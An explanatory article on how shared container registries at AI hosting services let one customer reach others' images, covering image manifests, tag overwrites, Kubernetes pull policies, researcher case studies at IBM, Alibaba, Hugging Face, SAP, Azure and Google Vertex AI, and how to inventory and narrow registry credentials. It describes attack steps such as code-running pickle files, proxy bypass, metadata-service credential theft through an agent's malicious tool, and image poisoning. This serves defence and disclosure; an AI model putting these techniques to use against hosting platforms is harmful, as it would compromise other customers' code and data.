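# Container registries as a route between customers of AI services

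## How a container image gets from a customer's upload to a running service

A container registry is a server that stores container images and sends them out on request. An image is a packaged file system with a start command, which a service uses to launch a program. Companies that host AI models, demo applications and agents run code that their customers supply, and they store the resulting images in registries shared by many customers. Each customer, or tenant, expects its code and data to be inaccessible to the others. A shared registry is one place where this separation can fail. On several platforms, researchers who began as ordinary customers obtained credentials that let them read other customers' images and, in some cases, overwrite them.

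How useful such a credential is to an attacker depends on how images are named and when a machine fetches a fresh copy.

### Why AI services run their customers' code

A provider could avoid much of the trouble by refusing customer code, but a customer who uploads only a model may still be uploading a program. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, saves model weights by default in Python's pickle format, according to *Pickle Scanning*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. If the function is Python's built-in `exec`, the argument can be any program, written as text. The guide's demonstration file prints a taunt and then returns the harmless data inside it, so a user would notice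 nothing wrong if an attacker left out the taunt.

Hugging Face advises against using pickle files in production, but they remain common. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), an account of its own scanning tool, the security firm Trail of Bits describes the format's pervasive use in major frameworks as a continuing risk of remote code execution for anyone who hosts models.

Other products openly accept customers' code. A customer who rents a training service supplies a training script. For demo applications, Hugging Face's *Docker Spaces* lets customers write their own Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building an image. The platform then builds and runs the image, so the customer's build commands run on the provider's machines. Amazon's hosted agent service accepts agents built without its own toolkit, but the customer must package them in a Docker container, according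 to AWS's *Get started without the AgentCore CLI*. In the manual route described in Strands Agents' *Python Deployment to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, the customer builds the image, pushes it to Amazon's registry service and then creates the agent from the image's address.

### One image from upload to start

Suppose a customer called Harrow runs a small translation service. Harrow uploads a web application, a list of the Python packages it needs, a file of model weights and a Dockerfile. The Dockerfile starts from a base image that the provider maintains, which already includes Python and graphics drivers. Later lines copy in Harrow's files, install the packages and set the start command.

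A build worker, the machine or container that turns a customer's files into an image, follows the customer's build instructions line by line. Installing a package can run any install script its author wrote, and a Dockerfile can contain any shell command. Customer code therefore first runs during the build, before the image exists.

Each step that changes files produces a layer, an archive of what the step added, altered or removed. The worker also writes a configuration, which holds the start command and environment variables. Last comes the manifest, a short text file that ties the parts together. Under the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Manifest Specification*, part of the common standard for container formats, a manifest lists one configuration and an ordered series of layers, base layer first, each with its size and digest. Without the fields for file types, and with the digests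 cut short, Harrow's might look like this:

```
{
  "schemaVersion": 2,
  "config": { "digest": "sha256:77b0...", "size": 7410 },
  "layers": [
    { "digest": "sha256:1c4e...", "size": 912004118 },
    { "digest": "sha256:e83d...", "size": 40211 },
    { "digest": "sha256:5a96...", "size": 188320045 }
  ]
}
```

A digest is a cryptographic hash of some bytes, with the name of the hash function in front. For SHA-256, the usual choice, it is `sha256:` followed by 64 hexadecimal characters. Anyone who has the same bytes can recompute it. If Harrow changes one character of the application, the layer that holds it gets a new digest. The manifest lists that digest, so the manifest is now a different text and has a new digest too. The manifest's digest thus fixes every file in the image, and "the digest of an image" normally means this one. (An image for several processor types has an index above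 its manifests. The index lists the manifests by digest, so the same reasoning holds one level up.)

The worker then pushes the image, that is, uploads it to the registry. In the distribution specification of the Open Container Initiative, the layers and configuration normally go first and the manifest last. A layer that the registry already holds, as it probably holds the provider's base layer, need not travel again. The manifest goes to an address such as this:

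```
registry.example/customers/harrow/translator:v1
```

The part before the first slash is the registry. `customers/harrow/translator` is the repository, a named collection of versions of one image, and `v1` is the tag, a readable label for one version. According to ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard*, a guide from an open-source registry tool project, the slashes imply no hierarchy even though they look like folder separators, so `a/b/c` and `a/b/c/d` are separate repositories. Only the registry's access rules can keep other customers out of Harrow's repository, whatever name is in the path.

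The provider's control software now creates a workload that names this address and assigns it to a node, a machine in the cluster that pulls (downloads) images and runs them. The node requests the manifest behind `v1` and fetches the layers it lacks. It checks each layer against the digest in the manifest, unpacks them in order and runs the start command, after which Harrow's translator is live.

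### The same tag, a different image

On Thursday Harrow fixes a bug and pushes again under the same tag:

```
Monday     translator:v1  ->  sha256:3f9a...
Thursday   translator:v1  ->  sha256:c071...
```

The address in the workload's settings is unchanged, but it now leads to different code. Monday's manifest may still be in the registry under its own digest, though `v1` no longer points to it. Unless the provider has locked the tag, anyone with a credential that permits pushes to this repository can move it in the same way, and in the registry an attacker's push looks the same as Harrow's.

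The checks during a pull do not stop an attacker who pushes a complete new image. The distribution specification describes a program that requests the image `library/ubuntu` with the tag `latest` from an untrusted registry, receives a manifest and verifies each layer against it. This catches a layer that someone has damaged or swapped without changing the manifest. But the attacker's new image comes with a manifest that matches its layers, so every check passes.

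When a node pulls an image by digest, it has the expected hash before it contacts the registry and can recompute the hash over whatever arrives. According to the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Spec*, this check depends on the digest itself reaching the user "in a secure manner". Pulling by digest therefore moves trust from the registry to the system that supplied the digest, which improves security only if an attacker with a registry credential cannot also write to that system.

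### Who holds which credential

A registry credential's scope is the set of actions it permits on particular repositories. Usually, the build worker can push the finished image and pull the base images it starts from, while nodes can only pull. The control software can do both, because it creates repositories, copies images and deletes old ones. The image format doesn't enforce this division. If a provider saves effort by giving the nodes the control software's credential, every node can overwrite images.

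The build worker is the difficult case, even when the provider has divided access rights well, because it needs write access and also runs customers' commands.

Nodes get their credentials in several ways. In Kubernetes, the open-source system that many providers use to run containers across a cluster, an operator can attach a stored secret to each workload. Kubernetes' *Images* recommends this method for private registries. The secret must be in the same namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster, as the workload. An operator can also put a credential in the node's configuration, or have the node run a plug-in that fetches one whenever the node needs an image.

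On rented cloud machines, such a plug-in often relies on the metadata service, a local address where programs can obtain the machine's credentials. This way, the operator doesn't have to copy passwords onto thousands of machines, and the credentials are usually short-lived. But unless the provider has blocked access to the service, a customer's program on the same machine may be able to obtain the same credentials, which would give the customer whatever rights the machine has.

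### When an overwritten image runs in someone else's account

Suppose another customer obtains a credential that can push to Harrow's repository and uses it to put an altered image under `v1`. Replacing an image that others will run is called poisoning. The overwrite has no immediate effect on Harrow, because the translator already running keeps the files it started with. The altered code runs only if Harrow's workload names the image by tag, a node pulls that tag after the overwrite, and nothing checks the content before the container starts.

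Whether a node pulls again depends on the workload's pull policy. Kubernetes has three:

| Pull policy | What the node does at a start | Default when the workload names | Effect of an overwritten tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Asks the registry what the tag points to now, then downloads any layers it lacks | The tag `latest`, or no tag | Altered code runs at the next start, on any node |
| IfNotPresent | Uses a local copy if there is one, otherwise pulls | Any other tag, or a digest | Altered code runs on nodes without a local copy |
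| Never | Uses a local copy or fails | Nothing; an operator must choose it | None through the registry |

"IfNotPresent" mostly delays the spread of an altered image. A node that ran the translator on Monday keeps using Monday's copy, while a node that joins the cluster on Friday has no copy and fetches the altered one. A service that adds machines when demand rises will put the altered image on them without anyone deploying anything. The Kubernetes documentation warns that even an innocent change to the image behind a tag can leave a mix of old and new code running under one name. An investigator who finds one clean copy of a workload therefore learns little about the others. The investigator also can't infer the policy from the tag, because Kubernetes sets the policy when someone creates the workload and doesn't update it if the tag later changes.

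Kubernetes recommends the AlwaysPullImages setting for clusters with many customers because it requires a valid credential every time a workload starts. Without it, a customer's workload can potentially start from any image already on the node, including another customer's private one. But the setting also makes each start use the image the tag currently points to, so an attacker who replaces that image doesn't have to wait as long for the replacement to run. Workloads avoid this risk only if they specify images by digest instead of tag.

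A newer feature, still in beta but on by default in Kubernetes 1.35, eases this. The node records which credentials have successfully pulled each image. A workload that presents one of those credentials can use the local copy without a new pull, but a workload that presents a different one has to go to the registry. By default, the check skips images that the node's Kubernetes agent didn't pull. When an operator first turns the feature on, every image already on the node is treated the same way, so an operator upgrading a shared cluster should clear the old images off the nodes first.

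A cluster can check an image's content by accepting only digests, not tags, or by applying an admission check, a rule that a workload must pass before the cluster accepts it. For example, the rule might require the image to carry a valid signature. Without either check, the altered translator starts with Harrow's environment variables and network access, and receives the texts that Harrow's users send in.

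The damage so far is limited to one account because `translator` is a customer image, built from one customer's files. A platform image, which the provider makes and runs for many customers, has a far larger reach, meaning the number of customers who would run altered code if someone misused the credential. The provider's base image is a particular risk because, if build workers fetch it by tag and an attacker overwrites that tag, every customer image they build afterwards contains the altered layer. Deploying Harrow's image by digest would not help then, because the digest would identify an image that already contained that layer.

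### Reading and writing do different harm

Someone with a pull-only credential can copy images and unpack them. The images contain the customer's source code, often its model weights, and sometimes passwords and access keys. Secrets get into images more easily than their owners expect, because a file that one build step writes and a later step deletes is still in the earlier layer. Docker Spaces reduces some of this risk by providing a secret to a build step as a temporary file that stays out of the image. However, one of the two examples in its documentation uses a secret as the address of a Git remote, and Git writes that address into a configuration file, which the layer then keeps. Pulling an image doesn't change what other customers run, but a key stolen from it can give access to systems well outside the registry.

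Under the conditions above, an attacker with push access can run code in other people's accounts. The attacker can also do less noticeable damage by replacing the model weights and leaving the program unchanged. TrendAI's *Silent Sabotage*, from the research arm of a security company, describes such tampering with models in registries that their owners had left exposed. The researchers found more than 8,000 exposed registries and judged the access controls on 70% of them too permissive; the faults included push rights. Misconfiguration had opened those registries to strangers, so the count doesn't measure how often one customer of an AI service can reach another's images. Trend Micro submitted a related case study to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and describes it as the first there to document a container-based attack path against AI infrastructure.

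ATLAS, which is produced by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists the technique as AML.T0010.004, "Container Registry". In its definition, an adversary compromises a victim's registry by uploading "a manipulated container image", which may contain a manipulated model, under a name or tag already in use there. People who rely on the registry, and automated build pipelines, may then pull the image, which compromises their AI supply chain in development or deployment. The entry covers only writing to a registry. Copying models out of one fits better under a separate technique, "AI Artifact Collection".

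The *Container Registry* page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, repeats the definition and does not yet link to any defences. In its July 2026 data, ATLAS grades the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", the grade for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

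## What attackers reached in shared registries, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, researchers described six cases in which they started with a customer's account on a hosted service and gained access to the provider's registry. Four involved services for running AI workloads. The two oldest involved hosted databases, whose providers also ran many customers' workloads on shared clusters and kept the software for them in a central registry.

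Reports of this kind can confuse three findings: a credential is described as having write access, the registry accepts a push made with it, and somebody has replaced an image other people run. Only the third is poisoning. The earliest case shows how much a credential's described access can differ from what the registry accepts.

### Two database services and their pull credentials

In 2022, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz rented a PostgreSQL database from IBM Cloud and exploited a flaw in a function that IBM had added to it. The flaw let them run commands on the underlying machine. According to Wiz's *Hell's Keychain*, they then reached the control interface of a Kubernetes cluster and read the secret that IBM's workloads used to pull images from private registries. The secret gave them access to hundreds of images, all belonging to IBM's managed database services.

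IBM's access-management service wrongly listed the key as able to read and write. Wiz discovered the error only when it tried to push a dummy image and the registry refused it.

Read access was still enough for a different attack. Wiz pulled only the images running in its own part of the cluster and searched them layer by layer for passwords. Some of the build commands recorded in the images' metadata contained the password to an internal store of software packages. The database machine could also connect to IBM's build servers. Wiz logged in and created a few files in the repositories that supply the PostgreSQL image, which proved that it could overwrite packages IBM would install on every PostgreSQL instance. An attacker who did so would not have needed to push an image, because IBM's next build would have included the altered package.

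IBM's security team noticed the researchers a day after they started and asked them to stop, but let them resume in July. Wiz reported the cluster and password problems on 24 and 25 August, and IBM had fixed everything by 3 September. IBM said it had no indication that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

At Alibaba Cloud, the credential for pulling images also allowed pushing them. Wiz again started inside a rented database, on the data-warehouse service AnalyticDB. The researchers gained full rights in their container, moved into a more privileged one beside it and broke out onto the node, a step known as a container escape. Wiz's *#BrokenSesame* reports that the cluster held the credential for Alibaba's private registry and that a test confirmed write access. The same registry supplied a second product, ApsaraDB RDS, so a customer of one database service could have replaced the other's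 software.

The workload settings in Wiz's report use the pull policy IfNotPresent, so an altered image would have spread only gradually, and only if those workloads referred to their images by tag. Wiz does not report overwriting any images, and its researchers stopped when they found other customers' databases on their node.

Alibaba limited the registry credential to pulling images and had deployed all its fixes by 12 April 2023. It told Wiz that it had monitored the tests and had traced all the relevant activity to the researchers through its logs. In a notice to customers, Alibaba Cloud says it detected the tests early and describes the cause as a privilege escalation flaw in an open-source PostgreSQL extension.

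### Write access at three AI services

The database researchers needed a software flaw to run their own code, but a customer of an AI platform usually doesn't need one, because the service is designed to run customers' code.

Wiz researchers ran code in two places in Hugging Face's Docker Spaces. They first put their program in a Dockerfile's start command, so it ran inside the finished application, an environment they found restrictive and well isolated. They then moved the program into a build instruction, so it ran on the build worker. From there they could see a network connection to the internal registry where the worker was pushing their image's layers. The registry also held other customers' images, and Wiz found that it could pull and overwrite all of them.

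If Harrow had hosted its translator on Spaces at the time, another customer's build could have pushed a different program to Harrow's repository. Harrow's application might then have run that program, depending on how Spaces named and fetched images, which Wiz does not describe. Wiz published the case in April 2024 and reports no overwritten images. It also uploaded a malicious pickle file and obtained secrets through Hugging Face's separate inference service, but it reports registry access only from the Spaces build.

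Wiz doesn't make the exact fault clear, which makes it hard to check a similar system for it. Wiz blames "insufficient scoping", which suggests that the build worker's credential had too many rights. But it also advises providers to require authentication even on internal registries, which suggests that this one may have accepted requests without any credential. The fix could therefore be either to narrow an existing credential or to start requiring one. Wiz also describes the registry's reach slightly differently in two places. In its original report it mentions "more" of Hugging Face's customers, while in an entry in its incident database it says the registry served all of them.

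When the research came out, Hugging Face said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit. Its statement discusses pickle files and the isolation of the machines that run models, but not the registry, so it does not show what changed there. By then Hugging Face was also a customer of Wiz, whose products it used to find vulnerabilities and monitor its cloud configuration.

SAP AI Core, a service companies use to train and run models, had better defences where customers' code ran. Researchers at Wiz signed up as a customer with basic permissions and submitted a training job. A proxy blocked almost all traffic from the job to SAP's internal network. The researchers got around it by running their job under the proxy's user ID, which the traffic rules exempted.

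Behind the proxy, Wiz's researchers found a server for Helm, a tool that installs software on Kubernetes clusters. The server required no authentication and, when queried, returned credentials for SAP's internal container registry and for its Artifactory server, which stores software packages and builds. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, both sets of credentials allowed reading and writing.

The Helm server also accepted requests to install software. Wiz used it to install a package that gave the researchers administrator rights over the whole cluster, which let them read the secrets stored there. One secret was an SAP access key for Google Container Registry, a hosted service where SAP kept more of its images. Wiz confirmed that the key gave read and write access.

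The images in both registries were SAP's own. Wiz judged that an attacker could have used them for a supply-chain attack on AI Core's services. The administrator rights also exposed credentials that customers had given AI Core for outside services. Wiz's own account, for example, had stored a Docker Hub credential so that AI Core could pull its images. An intruder could have used such a credential to reach a customer's private registry outside SAP.

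SAP needed more than one attempt to close the route:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Wiz reports its findings |
| 27 January | SAP replies and assigns a case number |
| 16 February | SAP fixes the first vulnerability and replaces the relevant secrets |
| 28 February | Wiz bypasses the fix with two new vulnerabilities and reports them |
| 15 May | SAP deploys fixes for all reported vulnerabilities |
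| 17 July | Wiz publishes the case |

The full repair took 111 days from the first report. Wiz says no customer data was compromised. Kovacs notes in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* that an attacker would have needed basic permissions on SAP's platform. That excludes strangers, but not customers or anyone who has stolen a customer's login.

The evidence on Azure Container Instances for GPU is thinner, since the main public source is the abstract of a conference talk. The service let customers of Microsoft's cloud rent single containers with graphics processors. Black Hat Asia's *Lost in Normalization* (2026) describes how researchers started in one isolated container and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the image of a sensitive internal component. They obtained the component's source code from the image and discovered two new vulnerabilities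 in the code.

The researchers combined these with other techniques and first stole the credentials of other customers' private registries. The rights each customer had given a credential would determine what an attacker could do with it. The researchers then gained write permission to a shared production registry used by Azure Container Instances itself. According to the abstract, this could have allowed an attacker to poison official images across the platform. The abstract does not say that the researchers changed any.

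*Push-Pull-Pwn*, a June 2026 Wiz talk on registry poisoning announced by Ben-Sasson (2026), also covers an Azure breach, which appears to be the same one. According to a conference summary of the talk, a path containing a backslash got past a proxy and gave the researchers access to a cluster across customer boundaries.

According to the Black Hat abstract, Microsoft retired the GPU service shortly after the disclosure. The flaws may not have been the reason, because Microsoft's *Deploy container instances that use GPU resources* already described the service as a preview, unsuitable for production, and directed users to its Kubernetes service. A later copy of the page gives the retirement date as 14 July 2025. Retiring the GPU option would not by itself have narrowed write access to a registry that the wider container service also used.

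### Reading without writing at Google

At both IBM and Azure, the researchers read the provider's own images and learned from them how to go further. In a case at Google, researchers also read the provider's images but went no further, as far as the published evidence shows.

*Double Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google service where customers deploy their own AI agents. The attack used an agent with a malicious tool built in. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them. The credentials belonged to a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages so that its service can use resources on the customer's behalf.

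The deployment logs contained the names of several private repositories owned by Google. Unit 42 tried to access them with an ordinary customer identity and was refused, which shows that Google had not left the images public. With the service agent's credential, Unit 42 downloaded images that form the core of the Reasoning Engine, the software behind Agent Engine. It could also list the contents of restricted repositories, including many images it had not known about.

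The images belonged to Google. Unit 42 does not report reaching another customer's images or data. The credential gave access to every storage bucket in the researchers' own project, where the agent was deployed. A real customer's buckets would be at risk from a malicious or compromised agent inside the company.

Unit 42 asked Google's security team whether anyone could use this access to modify production base images. Google replied that strong controls that cannot be overridden prevent the service agent from altering them. Unit 42 accepted this as confirmation that the design blocks poisoning between customers, and does not report attempting a push. Google knows its own permissions better than an outside researcher does, but its answer is a statement rather than a test result like the refused push at IBM, and it covers only production images.

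Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* treats the new documentation as the fix. Google also recommends that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions their AI agent needs.

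That advice protects a customer's data from a compromised agent, but it protects Google's repositories less, because a customer who wants to read them can keep the default identity. Unit 42 does not say whether Google has since withdrawn the service agent's access to the images. If Google has not, other researchers or attackers could study the images for flaws, as the Azure team did with the internal component it found.

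### Container escapes that stopped short of the registry

Wiz reached the registry at Alibaba through a container escape, but an escape does not always lead to a registry. The best evidence of this comes from a single vulnerability that Wiz used against several providers.

The vulnerability, CVE-2024-0132, was in NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. A specially made image could cause the toolkit to mount the host machine's files inside the container. The toolkit checked all the file paths before mounting any of them, but mounting one path could change where the next one led. Any service that ran customers' images with a vulnerable version was exposed. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

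*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) compares the results at Azure, Replicate and DigitalOcean. The first step was the same at all three, so the differences came from what each provider had made reachable from the node.

A conference summary of the same talk identifies the Azure service as Container Instances and says the researchers' escape from their container gave them no access to other customers. They did not reach the registry either, which makes this the clearest counterexample.

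At Replicate, a company that runs AI models for its customers, the escape led the researchers to the password for a central database that queued requests for many customers' models. Replicate's security staff noticed the intrusion while it was under way. Ben-Sasson and Riancho's slides for *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (2025) list the possible effects as reading public and private prompts, reading the models' answers and interfering with them. The slides show no access to a registry. One customer could therefore tamper with what another receives even if the provider's registry is well protected.

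DigitalOcean's Paperspace service was the worst affected. The node held powerful Kubernetes credentials, which the researchers used to list a cluster of more than 700 nodes. They could reach models, source code and customers' secrets. One slide shows a registry secret, but it is attached to the researchers' own container, and the slides do not show a push. The case therefore shows that the researchers controlled a cluster where registry credentials were stored, but not what those credentials allowed.

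Azure Container Instances' isolation held against the NVIDIA escape, but *Lost in Normalization* reports that it failed against an exposed image and two flaws in an internal component. Passing a test of one route does not show that a provider's isolation will hold against others.

### Faults in the registry itself

In all the cases so far, customers' code obtained access that the provider had made too broad or too easy to reach. A registry can also fail to enforce correct permissions. In November 2026, Red Hat patched two critical flaws in Quay, a registry product that organisations can run themselves. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw* (2026), one let an attacker access and overwrite private images across an entire registry. The other, which had different prerequisites, let an attacker steal tokens from another tenant's robot accounts, which automated systems use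 to log in.

A month earlier, Docker had fixed a two-year-old flaw in Docker Hub, the best-known public registry. *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when a user converted an account, the transferred tokens could be used to push images as somebody else. Docker found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Neither report concerns an AI service, but a provider that keeps customers' images in such a registry depends on the same checks.

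### The six cases compared

In every row below, the researchers started with a customer's ordinary access. "Write" refers to images in the registry.

| Service | What opened the registry | Read | Write | Whose images | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Cloud databases, 2022 | Pull secret in the cluster | Yes, hundreds of images | No, the registry refused a test push; Wiz could alter packages used in builds | IBM's | Fixed all reported flaws |
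| Alibaba Cloud databases, 2023 | Pull secret in the cluster | Yes | Yes, Wiz tested the credential | Alibaba's, for two services | Limited the credential to pulling |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Connection from the build worker | Yes | Yes, according to Wiz | Customers' | Said it had resolved all related issues |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Secrets from a Helm server and the cluster | Yes | Yes, Wiz confirmed it for the key to Google's registry | SAP's | Replaced secrets, then fixed all reported flaws |
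| Azure Container Instances for GPU, 2026 | Flaws in an internal component | Yes, at least the component's image | Yes, according to the researchers | Microsoft's; also credentials for customers' private registries | Retired the service |
| Google Vertex AI Agent Engine, 2026 | Service agent's credential from the metadata service | Yes | No, according to Google | Google's | Revised documentation and deployment process |

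The attackers in the table were researchers, and they confirmed write access more often than they used it. They had write access in four of the six cases, but no case report describes them replacing an image that another customer then ran. The closest example is a handful of test files that Wiz created in IBM's package repositories. The writable registry at Hugging Face held images built from customers' own files, while those at Alibaba, SAP and Azure held platform images, which have a larger reach.

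The announcement of *Push-Pull-Pwn* makes a stronger claim than the case reports. Ben-Sasson writes that in several engagements the team was able to "poison cloud images with our own custom code", and names Alibaba, IBM, SAP, Hugging Face and Azure as the talk's case studies. He does not say which of them this happened at, or whether anyone else ran the images. IBM is on the list even though its registry refused Wiz's push, so the phrase may loosely include tampering with a build's inputs. The announcement is good evidence that the researchers could alter what a registry served, but weak evidence that altered code reached a customer.

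The announcement also broadens what counts as reach, because production systems, test systems and developers' own computers may all pull from one registry. An attacker who overwrites an image there could get code onto machines that have no direct network connection to the customer's container, including the provider's staff computers.

As of December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning other customers' images on an AI platform. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the intruder that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company verified that its container images were clean. Poisoning images has worked outside AI platforms, where attackers have used stolen publisher credentials to push malicious versions of public images, according to Docker's *Trivy,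 KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026).

The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because a provider that has not searched its records for an overwrite cannot rule one out. IBM and Alibaba said they had found no sign of exploitation by others, and Alibaba based this on its logs. Hugging Face's 2024 statement includes no comparable finding about its registry, and the Black Hat abstract includes none about Azure's.

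Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security products, which have a reason to emphasise what an attacker could have done. Wiz wrote four of the six and appears to have presented a fifth, and Unit 42's report on Google advertises Palo Alto Networks' products. But in most of these cases the providers fixed the reported flaws or changed their systems, and Wiz reported that its own attempted push at IBM failed.

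Selection bias is the larger problem in estimating how common the weakness is. Researchers usually publish their successes and rarely give talks about attempts that a well-configured registry stopped. The NVIDIA study is a partial exception because it includes Azure's good result. But according to the conference summary, the escape worked at more than ten providers, and the talk describes only three of them.

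## Finding and narrowing the credentials that open the registry

In most of the six cases, researchers found a credential that a customer's code could reach and that carried more rights than the work there required. An operator can address either fault. Keeping credentials away from customers' code is better, but this can't be done completely because build workers have to push images and nodes have to pull them. The credentials that remain within reach of that code should therefore permit as little as possible. Before changing anything, the operator needs to know which credentials exist.

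### An inventory of identities

The inventory has one row for every identity that the registry accepts: programs, machines, staff and, where the registry answers requests without a login, anonymous callers. Suppose the provider that hosts Harrow's translator has 400 customers with one repository each, and 12 platform repositories whose images all 400 use. Its first inventory might look like this:

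| Identity | Can read | Can write | Could customer code use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control software | All 412 repositories | All 412 | Yes, if a customer's container can read the cluster secret that holds the credential |
| Build workers | All 412 | The 400 customer repositories | Yes, customers' build commands run on the same machine |
| Nodes | All 412 | None | Yes, through the metadata service |
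| Deployment tool | The 12 platform repositories | The 12 platform repositories | Yes, if the tool answers a customer's container without a login |
| Pipeline that builds platform images | The 12 platform repositories | The 12 platform repositories | Only through a package that the pipeline installs |
| Registry administrator | All 412 | All 412 | No, unless somebody has stored the password in the cluster |
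| Anonymous callers | None, according to the settings | None, according to the settings | Needs no credential, only a network path |

The registry's access settings supply the first three columns. Filling in the last column requires starting an ordinary customer's container and an ordinary build, then inspecting each from the inside.

The operator can start with cluster secrets, since the pull credentials at IBM and Alibaba were both stored there. The operator lists every secret that contains a registry credential and every account that can read it, then sends a request to the metadata service from the customer's container to check whether the machine's identity is available too. On a managed AI service, the cloud company may not regard such access as a fault. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes two ways for a user with few rights to obtain a powerful service identity on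 Vertex AI, and Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

Deployment tools hold registry credentials because they install the platform's own software, as the Helm server at SAP did. The operator should try to connect from the customer's container to each of these tools, the registry and the registry's login server. A successful connection isn't necessarily a weakness, but the operator should record it in the inventory.

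Some identities can't push images but can give themselves permission to do so. Mahon (2026) demonstrates in *Pandora's Container Part 1* that an Azure user with the general-purpose Contributor role can enable a registry's administrator account, read its passwords and log in with full access. Mahon also shows that a user with permission to create registry tokens can issue one to themselves, and that a user with permission to edit the registry's automated tasks can run commands under a task's identity. The inventory should count all these users as able to write.

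Each entry should also record whether someone has tested it. IBM's access-management service listed write access that its registry did not allow. The reverse error, a registry allowing write access that the service does not list, would be worse.

### Reach

A real inventory may run to hundreds of rows, so the operator needs an order in which to deal with them. The number of repositories that a credential can write is a poor guide, because one repository may serve a single customer and another may serve everybody. Reach is a better one: the number of customers who pull from any repository the credential can write. For a credential k,

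```
reach(k) = size of the union of P(r), over every repository r in W(k)
```

where W(k) is the set of repositories that k can write, and P(r) is the set of customers who pull from repository r. Taking the union means that a customer who uses several of the writable repositories counts once.

For the provider with 400 customers, the results are:

| Credential | Repositories it can write | Reach |
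|---|---|---|
| Shared push key | 412 | 400 |
| Build workers' key | 400 | 400 |
| Key for one customer's repository | 1 | 1 |
| Key for one platform repository | 1 | 400 |
| Nodes' pull key | 0 | 0 |

If the provider replaces the shared push key with 412 separate keys, each key can write to only one repository. Each of the 400 customer keys then reaches one customer instead of 400. Each of the 12 platform keys still reaches all 400, because every customer pulls from every platform repository. Splitting the keys therefore protects customers from one another's builds but does little to protect platform images, so the provider also has to keep the platform keys off any machine that runs customers' code.

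A reach of 1 can be harmless, for example when Harrow's build obtains a key that writes only to Harrow's own repository.

Pulls by builds and pulls by nodes both count. If every customer's image starts from the provider's base image, all 400 customers belong in P(r) for the base image's repository, even if no node pulls it directly. Build inputs that aren't images count too. The pull credential at IBM had a reach of zero, but the package-store password it led to reached every PostgreSQL customer. A package store that feeds platform images should have its own row.

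Reach is an upper limit, because digests and clean local copies protect some customers, and it doesn't count the provider's own machines. It also covers only write access, so the nodes' pull key has a reach of zero even though it can read the source code of 400 customers. The inventory therefore also needs to record how many customers' private images each credential can read.

The most urgent rows are those where customers' code can get a credential that reaches other customers. In the example, the build workers come first because their key reaches all 400 customers and customers' commands run alongside it every day.

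### How a registry issues a limited token

To narrow the build workers' key, the provider has to change what the registry will accept from it. Many registries use a protocol that Docker designed, which separates the stored credential from the token that accompanies each push or pull. Docker's *Registry authentication* sets out the exchange. When a build worker pushes Harrow's image, it goes like this:

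1. The worker starts the push without a token.
2. The registry refuses with the HTTP status 401 and a challenge, a header that gives the address of a token server and the scope the worker needs.
3. The worker asks the token server for that scope and proves its identity with its stored credential.
4. The token server looks up what this identity may do. It keeps only the actions that the worker has requested and the access list allows.
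5. The token server puts those actions into a signed token and returns it.
6. The worker repeats the push with the token. The registry checks the signature, the expiry time and the listed actions before it accepts the image.

The scope in the challenge is a short string:

```
repository:customers/harrow/translator:pull,push
```

It contains the type of resource, the name of the repository and the requested actions. The signed token lists the same information in a field called `access`. Without some of its other fields, Harrow's might read:

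```
{
  "sub": "build-worker-17",
  "aud": "registry.example",
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "access": [
    { "type": "repository",
      "name": "customers/harrow/translator",
      "actions": ["pull", "push"] }
  ]
}
```

`sub` is the identity that requested the token, `aud` is the registry that should accept it, and `exp` is the time it expires. A worker can't add another customer's repository to the token's access list, because the change would invalidate the signature.

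If the worker requests pull and push but may only pull, the token server returns a token for pulling and reports no error. If the worker has no rights, it receives a token with an empty list of permissions. The registry rejects the unauthorized operation later, when the worker attempts it. A successful login therefore doesn't show that an identity can push, and the token it receives may grant no access.

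These tokens last 60 seconds if the token server doesn't state a lifetime, though the sample reply in Docker's description sets it to an hour.

The token's narrow scope can mislead an operator, because the client chooses which scope to request. Suppose the worker's stored credential may write to all 400 customer repositories. In normal use each token still names one repository, so the logs don't show the wider access. An attacker who steals Harrow's token can write only to Harrow's repository, for a minute or so, but one who steals the stored credential can request a token for any customer's repository. To narrow the credential's access, the operator has to change the token server's access list.

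A client can request a refresh token along with its access token and use it later to obtain more access tokens for different scopes. In Docker's protocol, a refresh token has no expiry date. Docker's *Token Scope Documentation* warns that it isn't limited to particular repositories and that clients should send it only to the token server, not to the registry. An operator who finds a refresh token on a build worker should treat it like the stored credential.

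### Permissions in four registries

Registry products differ in how finely they let an operator divide access. Amazon Elastic Container Registry (ECR), Google Artifact Registry and Azure Container Registry are hosted services. Harbor is an open-source registry that organisations run themselves.

| Registry | Finest practical unit of permission | Lifetime of a login token | Defaults and grants to remove |
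|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ECR | One repository | 12 hours | Ready-made policies that cover every repository |
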